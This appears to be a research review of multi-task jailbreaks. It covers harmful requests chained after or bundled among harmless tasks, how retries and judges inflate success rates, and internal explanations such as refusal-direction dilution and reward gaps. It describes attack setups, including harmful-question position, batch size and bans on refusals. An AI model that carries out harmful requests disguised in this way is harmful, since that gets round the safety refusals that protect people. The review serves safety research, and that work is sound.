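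Later studies of document tasks mostly don't test whether a second task adds to the effect of the first. Chu and colleagues tested models as recent as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, but they gave each task separately, so their results cannot show whether one task makes a model more likely to perform the next. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) examines what happens inside Llama 3.1 8B when it refuses, and its example prompts also pair a single task with a short text. That study counts refusing to translate a dangerous question as an error. By that standard, much of the rise in Llama 2's process rate would be an improvement.

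Preparatory tasks may add little to the attack on some newer models. In Chu and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro gave harmful output for 61.4% of the texts when asked directly for a translation, and Qwen3 did so for nearly all of them. Gemini 3 Pro's rate is about the same as the share of diverse documents that Llama 2 translated after two preparatory tasks, though the two measures differ. An attacker gains nothing from preparing a model that would have translated the text anyway, so a chain of tasks matters most for a model whose safeguards are stricter for some tasks than for others, as Llama 2's were.

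The evidence is better for another kind of recent multi-turn attack. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* cites average attack success rates of 84% to 94% for conversations that escalate from innocuous requests to harmful ones, but doesn't give the number of attempts allowed. These rates make it more plausible that earlier compliance encourages later compliance. But the requests in those conversations become more harmful, so the rates can't substitute for a test of document tasks.

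Fu and colleagues detected refusals by matching a list of phrases, which adds a further doubt. The list includes fragments as short as "As an" and "Hello!", which could appear in a genuine answer. The more serious risk is that a model may word its refusals differently later in a conversation. If Llama 2 apologized in full the first time but declined more briefly the third time, and the list missed the shorter refusal, the process rate would rise even though the model was just as strict. This error would grow with the length of the chain and look just like compounding.

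The translations printed in the paper show that at least some of the effect is real. They follow the source point by point, although they leave many English words untranslated. The process rates don't measure how many of the other responses were as complete. People or a capable model could determine this by grading the responses for target preservation. Rerunning the experiment on a current model with chains of one to five tasks would show whether the gains continue.

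## What happens when a harmful request is bundled with harmless ones?

The two-step attack on Llama 2 took several messages, and all its tasks concerned the same document. A bundle puts every task into one prompt, and the harmless tasks may be unrelated to the harmful request. Larger bundles could help an attacker by making the model less likely to refuse. They could also help because each new combination is another chance to succeed. Some of the highest published success rates mix the two effects.

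### Early attacks that hid a request among other tasks

*Prompt Packer* (Jiang, Chen and Tang, 2023) wraps a harmful request inside a single larger task. In one version the model writes a reply for a fictional character, and in the other it continues a novel. On 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, the novel-writing version raised the attack success rate against GPT-4 from 7% to 97%.

To reach that rate, the program made up to five attempts per request, and it made up to ten for the character version. ChatGPT judged the answer after each attempt, and the program tried again if the answer was harmless. If each attempt independently had a 50% chance of success, 97% of requests would succeed within five attempts. Retrying also gives ChatGPT more chances to misjudge an answer, and it agreed with human annotators on only 82% of the novel-version answers they checked.

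Saiem, Shanto and colleagues (2024), in *SequentialBreak*, came closer to a true bundle by putting one harmful prompt into a series of harmless ones. They presented the series as a list of questions, an unfinished dialogue or the levels of a game, and sent each combined prompt once. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 84% to 99% of 100 requests, depending on the template. The template mattered more for Llama 3, whose rate ranged from 35% to 99%.

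Because they allowed only one query per request, their test of bundle size is free of the retry problem. They varied the number of levels in one of the games and measured these attack success rates, in percent:

| Model | 3 levels | 4 levels | 5 levels | 6 levels | 7 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 57 | 58 | 74 | 74 | 78 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65 | 88 | 94 | 91 | 94 |

Attacks succeeded more often in games with more levels, but the position of the harmful prompt may explain part of the increase. When Saiem and colleagues varied that position in the longer game, the success rate against Llama 3 was 2% in the first position, 59% in the second and third, and 80% in the fourth. The three-level game has no fourth position, and its success rate against Llama 3 was 57%, about the same as in the second and third positions of the longer game. The extra levels may therefore have helped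 mainly by allowing the harmful prompt to come later. This explanation fits Gemma 2 less well, because the success rate against it was 88% in the second position and 86% in the third, but only 65% in the three-level game.

### One harmful question among math problems

Kim and colleagues dropped the fictional setting. Their standard prompt lists one harmful question and eleven school math problems. Earlier work on batches of questions, such as *Efficient but Vulnerable* (Yue and Yao, 2025), examined a different threat, in which an instruction planted in one question corrupts the answers to the others.

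The tests, run in April 2026, covered three small open models and three commercial ones, using 100 requests from JailbreakBench and 313 from StrongREJECT, two standard test sets. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Model | JailbreakBench, alone | JailbreakBench, in a batch | StrongREJECT, alone | StrongREJECT, in a batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 55 | 0.6 | 71.3 |
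| Phi-4 14B | 0 | 65 | 0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2 | 82 | 0.6 | 85.3 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 0 | 52 | 0.3 | 40.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 66 | 0.3 | 74.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 53 | 0.6 | 59.1 |

Kim and colleagues don't state how many attempts they allowed per request, but their design suggests only one. They used a fixed template and batch size, set the models to always pick the most likely next word, and call the attack "single-step". Retries therefore probably didn't affect these rates.

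They did adjust the harmful question's position for each model, putting it first in the list for Phi-4 and second for the other five. If they picked these positions after seeing results on the same requests, the table somewhat overstates the attack's success. Averaged over different positions, the JailbreakBench rate was 41.3% for Llama 3.1 and 28.3% for Phi-4, which is less than half of Phi-4's rate in the table.

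Harmful questions generally worked best early in a batch. In batches of seven, Llama 3.1's rate was 41% with the harmful question first and 5% with it last, and GPT-5.3's fell from 51% to 33%. Saiem and colleagues found nearly the reverse on Llama 3, so a rule about position from one kind of bundle doesn't carry over to another. Perhaps a game needs a few levels to establish its fiction before the harmful prompt, whereas a list of unrelated questions has no fiction to establish.

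The prompt also contains instructions on how to answer, including a ban on refusals and warnings. To test whether these instructions explain the attack's success, Kim and colleagues sent them with only the harmful question. The success rate was 3% for Llama 3.1 and 1% for Phi-4, GPT-5.3 and Claude, so the instructions rarely work without the other questions.

The results include no rate for a batch of twelve questions without the ban on refusals. This fourth measurement is needed to tell whether the effects of batching and the ban add up or depend on each other. It also matters in practice, because a business that batches its customers' questions to save money has no reason to forbid refusals, and these results don't show how often a model would answer a harmful question in one of its batches.

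The rate depended partly on the content of the other questions. Replacing the math problems with questions related to the harmful one lowered it from 55% to 31% for Llama 3.1, from 65% to 12% for Phi-4 and from 52% to 42% for GPT-5.3. On Llama 3.1, coin-flip puzzles worked about as well as math, and a set of general instructions worked somewhat less well (42%).

Adding more harmful questions also made the attack less effective. With two harmful questions among the twelve, GPT-5.3's rate dropped from 52% to 9%, and with three it dropped to zero. Llama 3.1's rate fell more gradually, to 45% and then 32%. It is therefore the harmless questions that weaken refusal in these batches, and an attacker can't use one batch to collect many forbidden answers at the same rate.

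### Is it the number of questions or the length of the prompt?

Each added question also makes the prompt longer, and other researchers have found that long prompts can weaken refusal. Kim and colleagues compared their batch with two kinds of attack that rely on filling the context. A long-context attack surrounds the harmful request with thousands of words of text. A worked-example attack shows the model many harmful questions with answers, in the hope that it will continue the pattern. All results below are for Llama 3.1 8B on JailbreakBench.

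| Attack | Average length (tokens) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Batch of 12 questions | 906 | 55 |
| Long-context attack | 6,654 | 40 |
| 12 worked examples | 668 | 0 |
| 128 worked examples | 5,606 | 0 |

The batch did better than the long-context attack while using about a seventh as much text. Worked examples failed completely, whether they were harmful or harmless. A batch contains no answers for the model to copy, so imitation probably doesn't explain its success.

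However, these prompts differ in much more than length, including in what they tell the model to do. A second experiment isolates length better. Kim and colleagues padded a batch of twelve questions for Qwen3 8B with irrelevant text, increasing its length from 936 tokens to 4,000, and the success rate fell from 82% to 79%. Making a batch longer therefore doesn't make the attack more successful, at least for a model that already answers most of the harmful questions. Replacing the eleven math problems with ordinary prose of the same length would show whether the model has to be given other tasks or whether any harmless text around the question is enough.

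The attack's success rate rises steeply over the first few questions in a batch, then levels off at a point that depends on the model. GPT-5.3 answered 54% of the harmful questions in batches of seven and 52% in batches of twelve, with the harmful question second each time, so its rate had already levelled off by seven. Llama 3.1 went from 48% to 55%, a difference that could be chance in a sample of 100. Phi-4, with the harmful question first, went from 37% to 65%, so its rate was still rising after seven.

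Kim and colleagues increased the batch beyond twelve questions, to as many as 90, for Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, but the attack's success rate did not rise for either model. When the rate stopped rising for Llama 3.1, the attack was still failing on 45% of the requests. Two measurements of the models' inner workings and training incentives flatten in a similar way, which also suggests that the success rate did not level off only because it was nearing 100%.

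### Rewritten bundles and 101 attempts

Kim and colleagues left the harmful question recognizable as a separate item. Tian and Tandon instead had a second model, Qwen3-32B, blend the harmful request with one to five auxiliary tasks. They took 100 target tasks from JailbreakBench and 50 auxiliary tasks, such as translating a sentence or extracting information, from a public collection. For every target and bundle size, they drew 20 sets of auxiliary tasks at random, favoring those that a safety classifier rated least harmful. Qwen3-32B then wrote one query for each set, for a total of 10,000.

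Qwen3-4B, a small open model, carried out 3% of the harmful requests when asked directly. With one auxiliary task, the cumulative rate rose to 86%, and with up to five it reached 96%. A later version, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, carried out none of the direct requests, 35% with one auxiliary task and 73% with up to five. Mistral 7B already complied with 60% of the direct requests, and its rate rose to 99% with auxiliary tasks.

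The jump from 3% to 86% can't be attributed solely to adding one small auxiliary task, because another model also reworded the request and the number of attempts rose from 1 to 21. Each larger bundle size then added another 20 attempts, up to 101.

Retries alone can raise a success rate dramatically. If each attempt has a chance *p* of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is

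1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An attack with a 10% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 20 independent attempts about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰), slightly above the measured 86%.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call comparing the best of many attempts with a single attempt an apples-to-oranges comparison. Without using any attack, they sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier benchmark had reported 31% for the same model and requests with one attempt each. Some of the requests were barely harmful, which inflates both rates, and the two studies used different judges. Even so, the gap shows how much retrying can raise the success rate without any auxiliary tasks.

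The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate how often a single bundled query succeeded. The calculations in the next two paragraphs are this reference's own, and they treat the 20 queries for each request as independent draws. If all requests were equally hard, a success rate of about 9% per query would give Qwen3-4B its 86% within 20 attempts. If some requests are easier than others, the average rate per query must be higher, because further successes on an easy request don't raise the cumulative rate. Queries with one auxiliary task therefore succeeded at least about 9% of the time on average, compared with 3% for direct requests. The published rates can't be used to determine whether the improvement was much larger than this threefold minimum.

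For the more resistant Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 2%. The model refused all 100 direct requests, but 100 requests are too few to rule out a true compliance rate of 2% or 3%. The published figures are therefore consistent with a single bundled query working hardly better than a direct request.

The later gains are even harder to credit to the extra tasks. Suppose larger bundles worked as well on this model as those with one auxiliary task, with each set of 20 queries succeeding on 35% of the remaining requests. After five sets, the cumulative rate would be 1 − 0.65⁵, or 88%, compared with the actual 73%. This doesn't show that larger bundles worked worse, because some requests are surely harder than others, which would slow the rise. But the 80 additional attempts could easily account for the whole increase from 35% to 73%, even if the auxiliary tasks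 after the first contributed nothing.

Retries also give the judge more chances to mistake a failed answer for a success. If a judge makes this mistake on 1% of failed answers, attacks on a model that always refuses would be counted as successful for 18% of requests within 20 attempts, and for 64% within 101. Tian and Tandon used one automatic classifier to label every answer, so even a small error rate would affect their results.

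The wording of the query also affected the results. When the smaller Qwen3-14B wrote queries from the same bundles, with the same number of attempts, the final rate for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 was 57% instead of 73%, so the difference comes from how the rewriting model phrased the tasks. A rewrite may also soften the request. In the lemon cake example, a demand for the banned recipe could become a question about how bakers generally make such cakes, which a model might answer with or without a translation task attached. Twenty rewrites of the harmful request with no auxiliary task would separate the effect of rewording from the effect of bundling, but the study has no such comparison.

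Tian and Tandon acknowledge that larger bundles also came with more attempts. They could separate the effect of bundle size from the effect of extra attempts by reporting the success rate of the 2,000 queries at each bundle size, using the labels they already have.

### How much of the request survives?

They do report target preservation, scored from 0 to 1, separately for each size. The direct scores are averages over 100 responses, and all the others are averages over 2,000.

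| Auxiliary tasks | Mistral 7B | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct request) | 0.233 | 0.135 | 0.128 | 0.108 | 0.105 | 0.098 |
| 1 | 0.106 | 0.114 | 0.090 | 0.087 | 0.092 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 0.078 | 0.104 | 0.079 | 0.074 | 0.083 | 0.072 |
| 3 | 0.070 | 0.105 | 0.079 | 0.067 | 0.080 | 0.065 |
| 4 | 0.067 | 0.114 | 0.075 | 0.063 | 0.077 | 0.064 |
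| 5 | 0.061 | 0.112 | 0.068 | 0.057 | 0.076 | 0.068 |

In all six models, bundles of every size scored lower on average than direct requests. The largest single drop came with the first auxiliary task. After that, scores kept falling slowly for four models but showed no clear trend for Gemma 3 and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507.

Bundling makes the attack succeed more often, but its responses deliver less on average. Tian and Tandon caution that the success measure takes the best of many attempts, while the other measure averages them all. Bundles could lower the average by producing more refusals, more answers that address only the auxiliary tasks, or less detailed answers to the target task. These failures don't matter to an attacker who keeps only the best of 101 responses.

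Even so, Mistral's fall from 0.233 to 0.061 means that a typical bundled query got much less out of the model than a direct request did. If a model complies with most direct requests, an attacker with one attempt would probably do better to ask directly.

The smaller differences are less reliable. Qwen3-4B's drop from 0.105 to 0.092 could be chance, because the direct score is based on 100 responses. Very low preservation scores are also hard to interpret. According to the success classifier, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 carried out none of the direct requests, yet it scored 0.098 on them for preservation, higher than for any bundle. The model that graded preservation evidently gave partial credit to responses that the success classifier marked as failures. Some of this model's drop in score from direct requests to bundles may therefore reflect a change in how it refuses rather than in how much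 it helps.

Two token limits could also have lowered the scores as bundles grew. Qwen3-32B had at most 120 tokens to write each query, whether it combined two tasks or six, so the target task got a smaller share of the words in larger bundles. The responding models then had at most 512 tokens to answer all the tasks, so a model that attempted every task could have run out before finishing the target.

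Models don't necessarily do each task worse when given many at once. In tests by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5.3 solved 96.6% of school math problems one at a time and 97.2% in sets of twelve. Phi-4's accuracy changed almost as little, but Llama 3.1's dropped from 83.3% to 76.4%. It is less clear whether harmful answers keep their quality, because Kim and colleagues did not grade how complete they were. The examples they print from commercial models are three short steps each.

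### Tasks or attempts?

The main evidence that harmless tasks weaken refusal comes from the batches of math problems, where the attack success rate rose from almost nothing to more than half, apparently with a single attempt. This strongly supports a combined effect from the first several harmless tasks, but is weaker evidence about the first one alone. The most prominent figure for that first task is the jump to 86% on Qwen3-4B, and much of that jump could come from rewording and 20 extra attempts.

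Adding more tasks seems to make little difference once the effect has set in. The effect set in by seven questions for GPT-5.3 and later for Phi-4, and going from 12 questions to 90 brought no further gain in either model tested. Tian and Tandon's cumulative rates kept rising, but this is consistent with the other results because additional attempts would raise those rates anyway. An experiment could measure each task's contribution directly by giving bundles of one to six tasks the same number of attempts and using reworded single requests as the baseline.

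## Why would extra tasks weaken refusal?

A chain of document tasks and a batch of unrelated questions both make models refuse less often, but possibly for different reasons. Researchers have offered five main explanations, which concern how developers train models, what a model has already done in the conversation, and how it processes the prompt internally.

### Safety training may cover too few tasks

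Fu and colleagues suspect a mismatch between instruction tuning and safety training. Instruction tuning often includes long documents, while the safety examples of 2023 were mostly short questions, so a model practices following instructions about documents far more than refusing them. It should therefore refuse less often as its input looks less like a short question.

To test this, Fu and colleagues sorted harmful answers from BeaverTails by length and compared the 1,000 longest, the 1,000 shortest and a random 1,000. Under most tasks, the model processed the longest documents most often, as predicted. The exceptions were restoring capital letters and predicting the next sentence. They suggest that instruction-tuning datasets seldom include these two tasks, so the model never developed a strong tendency to perform them on long texts. But they took the wording of both tasks from FLAN, an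 instruction-tuning collection, so the tasks can't be entirely absent from such datasets.

The three sets also differ in more than length. A long answer may be milder than a short one, or its harmful part may be a smaller share of the text. In a cleaner test, Chu and colleagues lengthened the same texts by repeating them, which made little difference to most models' translations.

Translation is a bigger problem for this explanation. Fu and colleagues name it alongside summarization as a common instruction-tuning task, so Llama 2 should have refused it relatively rarely, yet it refused translation more than any other task. Its safety training may have included harmful translation requests. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot directly measure how training balanced usefulness against safety.

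There is better evidence that the form of a task matters. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, both with and without the four answer options. With the options, the models almost never refused, even on questions that Llama 3.1 refused in most of ten attempts without them.

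The instruction to reply with a single letter weakened refusal more than the answer options did. For questions that Llama 3.1 usually refused in open-ended form, the chance that its reply would begin like a refusal was still about 50% when the prompt showed the options. It fell to about 5% when the prompt also included the instruction.

These are short questions, which safety training should cover best. The result suggests a narrower mismatch, in which models learn to refuse when they are about to write an explanation but do so less reliably when producing other kinds of output. A simpler explanation is that an instruction to answer with only a letter rules out a refusal. Either way, the mismatch can explain why one task is weakly aligned, but not why performing it would make the model less likely to refuse the next one.

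### Does complying once lead to complying again?

Fu and colleagues propose that a model has a kind of inertia, so once it starts answering, it continues without checking again for harm. To test this, they changed their two-step attack on Llama 2 so that the summary and the sentiment judgment always used one fixed document, while the target task used each of 1,000 others.

They tried three fixed documents: the most toxic in their collection, the least toxic, and a safe text from BeaverTails. The table gives process rates in percent, and the averages over all eight target tasks are this reference's own calculations.

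| Document used for the first two tasks | Most toxic 1,000, translation | Most toxic 1,000, average | Least toxic 1,000, translation | Least toxic 1,000, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no preparation) | 2.3 | 8.3 | 19.0 | 26.8 |
| Same as the target | 36.7 | 33.6 | 58.2 | 54.6 |
| Most toxic document | 39.6 | 36.2 | 62.1 | 56.7 |
| Least toxic document | 37.1 | 34.9 | 59.5 | 55.7 |
| Safe text | 43.9 | 40.6 | 68.4 | 62.1 |

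Preparing with the safe text weakened refusal most. It worked better than the most toxic document in 14 of 16 comparisons, and better than the target document itself in 12. The earlier exchange therefore doesn't need to contain anything harmful, which counts against the idea that a model gets used to a dangerous text by working on it.

Fu and colleagues conclude that a milder first document weakens refusal more because it leads the model to prioritize usefulness. Their results support this only for the safe text. The least toxic document, which still answered a harmful request, weakened refusal less than the most toxic one in 12 of the 16 comparisons.

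Whether the model agreed to the first two tasks may matter more. Llama 2 would almost certainly have summarized a safe text, but it may have refused to summarize either of the harmful ones, and the paper doesn't report whether it did. Each row also depends on a single fixed document, so the safe text's advantage could come from its length or style. Repeating the experiment with a few dozen safe texts, and with ordinary chat in place of the documents, would show what kind of earlier compliance the effect requires.

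Inertia fits the chains of document tasks fairly well. It would explain why Llama 2's process rates for several targets rose to about the rate at which it had agreed to summarize. But it can't explain the batches of questions that Kim and colleagues tested. If a model answers a list in order and the harmful question comes first, the model has not yet complied with anything when it reaches that question. Inertia predicts that such attacks will usually fail and that later positions will work better. Phi-4 showed the opposite pattern in batches of seven:

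| Position of the harmful question | 1st | 2nd | 4th | 6th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate against Phi-4 (%) | 37 | 17 | 14 | 4 | 3 |

Worked examples failed against Llama 3.1, which supports the same conclusion because a prompt with 128 answered questions is full of apparent compliance. But the attacker supplied those answers, so they may not affect the model as its own earlier replies would. In the game-like bundles of Saiem and colleagues, Llama 3 was more vulnerable when the harmful prompt came later, which inertia may partly explain.

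### A weaker training signal

Kim and colleagues looked for an explanation in the scores that guide safety training. They had four public reward models score the three possible responses to a batch with one harmful question: refusing everything, refusing only that question, or answering everything.

They then calculated the reward gap, which is how much higher a reward model scores a safe response than the harmful one:

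reward gap = score of the safe response − score of answering everything.

A response can be safe by refusing everything or by refusing only the harmful question, so there are two such gaps. In all four reward models, both gaps shrank as the batch grew. Beyond a certain batch size, answering everything scored higher than refusing everything. Where refusing only the harmful question still scored higher than answering everything, its lead kept shrinking.

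A response that withholds eleven harmless answers to avoid giving one harmful one is unhelpful, and a good reward model should take that into account, so it isn't necessarily a fault that refusing everything loses its lead. The gap for refusing only the harmful question is more informative, because that response still answers every harmless question.

Averaging might explain part of the decline in this second gap. Suppose a reward model scores a response by roughly averaging the quality of its answers, and that refusing the harmful question scores 6 points higher than answering it when it is the only question. The two responses to a batch differ in one answer, so the gap would be 3 points with two questions, 1 point with six and half a point with twelve. Like the measured gaps, this curve falls steeply and then levels off. The reward model could penalize the harmful answer equally in every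 batch and still produce this pattern, because that answer is a smaller share of the response as questions are added.

Kim and colleagues considered another objection, that the reward models were merely reacting to an unfamiliar format. To test this, they kept the format fixed and changed the harmful content. The gaps were larger with two harmful questions in the batch than with one, and they shrank less when the harmful question came last. In both cases the attack also succeeded less often. Averaging could explain the first result, since two answers would differ instead of one. It doesn't explain the effect of position, so something else must also be involved.

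These scores may not explain how a model behaves. Reinforcement learning pushes a model toward responses that score higher, and a small gap in scores gives only a small push. This applies to batches only if the training includes them. If it doesn't, the model's behavior on batches reflects how it generalizes from single questions. The reward models would then be an analogy, since they too learned mostly from other kinds of examples and their preference for safe responses weakens in a similar way.

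Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the laboratories' own reward models are not public. Four public reward models agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but three of them are built on Llama models with 8 billion parameters, so they are hardly independent. Their scores can't show why GPT-5.3 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers harmful questions in batches. The closest to a causal test was retraining a model to prefer the safe response in a batch, which sharply reduced the attack's success.

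### A diluted refusal signal

The next explanation requires a way to measure refusal inside a model. At each layer, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each position in the text. Researchers can treat this list as a point in space and look for directions that correspond to particular behaviors.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction for refusal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average activation from the other:

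*r* = average activation on harmful instructions − average activation on harmless instructions.

They did this at every layer and at several positions just after the instruction, which gave many candidate directions. They kept the one that best turned refusal off when removed and on when added, while changing the model's other behavior as little as possible.

Removing the direction means subtracting the part of every activation that points along it. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but with the direction removed they refused far fewer and often gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, refused to list the health benefits of yoga and warned that yoga could be dangerous. These interventions are evidence that the direction causally influences refusal, because the researchers changed the direction itself and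 the models' behavior changed as a result.

The strength of the signal in a given prompt is usually measured by cosine similarity, which compares the direction of an activation *h* with the refusal direction *r*:

cos(*h*, *r*) = (*h* · *r*) / (‖*h*‖ ‖*r*‖).

The score is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Even plainly harmful prompts score well below 1. In Llama 3.1 8B, Epifantsev and colleagues measured about 0.34 for a harmful comparison set and 0.03 for a harmless one. Hazardous questions that the model usually refused scored 0.11 to 0.12 in open-ended form but only 0.035 to 0.038 as multiple choice, close to the score of the harmless set.

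Kim and colleagues measured the score at the last token of a batch prompt, just before the model begins its answer, on a scale where a single harmless prompt scores 0 and a single harmful one scores 1. The score fell toward 0 as they added harmless questions, and their batches averaged 0.147. Unrelated math problems lowered the score more than questions related to the harmful one, and they also made the attack more successful.

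In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues examined where the signal fades. They trained two linear probes, simple classifiers that use a model's activations, to tell 520 harmful prompts from 520 harmless ones. One used Llama 3.1's activation at the end of the harmful question, and the other used its activation at the end of the whole prompt. On single prompts held back for testing, they were right 99.5% and 100% of the time, respectively.

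In batches, the first probe still gave the harmful question a 90.7% probability of being harmful. The probability from the second probe fell as the batch grew:

| Questions in the batch | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm at the end of the prompt (%) | 84.6 | 66.9 | 42.2 | 39.1 | 17.1 |

Llama 3.1 therefore represents the harm at the harmful question, but less of that information reaches the point where the answer begins. Questions after the harmful one can affect activations later in the prompt but not the first probe's reading, because these models compute each activation only from the text up to its position.

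This explanation is consistent with other evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately. *Minionese* (2026), a paper on safety across languages, reviews research that found a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a refusal direction just after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the input as harmful. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) studies reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. It reports that a probe's refusal signal drops sharply on harmful prompts, and links the drop to a small share of the model's components.

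Dilution can also explain the effect of position. A harmful question at the end of a batch comes right before the answer, so the harmless text dilutes its signal less. This fits the low success rates for harmful questions placed last.

Still, the falling probe score may be weaker evidence for dilution than it appears. The probes were trained on prompts that were either entirely harmful or entirely harmless, and a score of 17% could be a reasonable description of a list with one harmful question and nine math problems. Dilution explains the attack only if the model's decision to refuse depends on how harmful the prompt seems overall, and a probe can't establish that it does.

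The end of the prompt may also be the wrong place to measure the refusal score. A model that answers questions one at a time can refuse the harmful one when it gets there, and models sometimes do. The signal at the end of the prompt might mainly determine whether the model refuses the entire batch. Measuring the score again just before each answer would show whether the signal returns when the model reaches the harmful question.

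The score doesn't translate directly into behavior either. After Kim and colleagues retrained a model on batches, its average score rose only from 0.147 to 0.404, less than halfway to the score for a single harmful question. Yet the attack almost never worked on their retrained models. Either a moderate signal is enough for refusal, or the retrained model also refuses in some way the score doesn't measure.

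Other research makes the second possibility plausible. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds distinct directions for them. The directions for safety refusals are closer to one another than to those for refusals based on a model's limited abilities. Arditi and colleagues caution that their direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Removing the direction is also less precise in reasoning models. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), doing so in four of them increased harmful compliance less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and typically lowered their performance on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%.

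Only one of these experiments intervenes on the mechanism by which a task suppresses refusal. Epifantsev and colleagues identified the attention heads (components that carry information from earlier parts of a text to later ones) that contributed most to Llama 3.1's choice of answer letter. They disabled the top ten heads on questions that the model usually refused in open-ended form but answered correctly as multiple choice. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 77% to 65%, and the probability of starting a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%. Disabling random heads in the same layers changed little.

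This suggests that carrying out the task competes with refusing, at least in that model. But a 5% chance of refusal is far below the model's open-ended rate for those questions, and refusal did not return at all in Qwen3. The mechanism probably involves more than a few attention heads. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that disabling each head of a small Qwen model in turn revealed no single head that refusal depended on.

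### Is the model overloaded?

People make more mistakes when they have to keep track of too much at once. *Cognitive Overload Attack* (Upadhayay, 2024) applies this idea to language models, arguing that their safeguards fail when a prompt demands more processing than the model has capacity for. *Cognitive Overload* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that three kinds of overload jailbroke every model studied. These results show that demanding prompts can defeat safeguards, but not that a lack of capacity is the reason.

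If extra tasks weaken refusal by overloading the model, they should also make it worse at ordinary work. But in tests by Kim and colleagues, batching barely changed the math accuracy of GPT-5.3 and Phi-4, although both models answered many more harmful questions. Llama 3.1 did get worse at math, so overload could contribute there. Overload could also cause safety checks to fail before arithmetic does, but testing that would require an independent measure of load.

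The attack in *Adjacent Words, Divergent Intents* (2025) seems more likely to cause overload, because it interleaves the words of two tasks and makes the model handle both at once. But the paper reports that models still answered both tasks well. When Kim and colleagues compared the two attacks on Qwen3 8B with its written reasoning turned on, they saw different failures. With interleaved words, the reasoning focused on the format and didn't identify the harm. With a batch, the reasoning identified the harm and considered refusal, but the model answered anyway. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what a model computes, but in this case it agrees with the probe that still detected the harmful question.

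Extra material may weaken refusal by drawing attention away from the harmful request, which is a more specific version of the overload idea. Each attention head in a model gives earlier parts of the text weights that determine how much each part influences the current step. Arditi and colleagues studied this in a small Qwen model by adding a string of characters that reliably defeated its refusals. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the harmful instruction to the string, and the refusal score fell to about the level of a harmless prompt. Random strings of the same length left the score high, so extra text alone wasn't enough.

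Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, found a similar effect when a reasoning model worked through a long harmless puzzle before a harmful request. As the puzzle reasoning in Qwen3-14B grew longer, the refusal signal weakened and the harmful request received less attention relative to the puzzle. Disabling the attention heads with this pattern weakened the signal more than disabling random heads did. This shows that these heads support refusal, but not that their shift in attention makes the attack succeed. A more direct test would be to return their attention to the harmful request and see whether the model refuses.

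Kim and colleagues report the reverse for batches. Models attended more to the harmful question when the attack succeeded than when it failed, and they conclude that distraction doesn't explain the attack. But they measured attention while the model was writing its response to that question. A model has to keep attending to a question to answer it, but not to write an apology. The higher attention could therefore result from answering, rather than show that the model attended closely to the question when it decided whether to answer. Measuring attention at the end of the prompt, in the heads that contribute most to refusal, would avoid this problem.

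The length controls are stronger evidence against simple overload. Kim and colleagues padded a batch of twelve questions with irrelevant text and, separately, added more questions. Neither change made the attack more successful, though both should have if the added text were using up a limited capacity.

These results rule out a steady effect of length beyond twelve questions, but they don't show what happens with fewer questions, where most of the increase occurs. A small amount of any unrelated text may cause most of that increase, with further text adding nothing. The results also don't contradict the puzzle experiments, because the model wrote thousands of words of reasoning itself in those experiments, while the padding in the batch required no work from it.

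### Which explanations can be true together?

Several of these explanations describe different stages of the same process. Narrow safety training could leave a model with a refusal signal that works well for a single question but poorly for a batch. The shrinking reward gap would help explain why more of the same training might not fix this by itself, since a model gains little reward for refusing one question among many. Inside the model, the weakness would then appear as dilution, and a shift of attention away from the harmful question could be one cause.

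In a conversation with several messages, inertia could operate alongside all of these by adding the influence of the model's earlier answers. It probably matters less in a single prompt. The general claim that a model runs out of capacity is the hardest to reconcile with the other explanations, because models can recognize the harmful question and solve the accompanying problems correctly and still fail to refuse.

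Experiments have not yet shown that each step causes the next. Adding or removing the refusal direction changes whether a model refuses, and changing the first document changes how often Llama 2 processes later ones. But the reward gaps, refusal scores and probe readings have only been shown to correlate with the attack's success rate as batches grow. All three could be side effects of adding more harmless text to the prompt.

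An experiment on open models could settle much of this. Researchers could take batches of questions, one of them harmful, that a model normally answers in full, and add the refusal direction until the score matches that of a harmful question asked alone. If the model then refused the harmful question and still answered the rest, dilution would be a good explanation of the failure. If it refused everything, the direction would be too general to explain how a model picks out one question in a list. If it still answered everything, the falling score would probably be a side effect rather than the cause.

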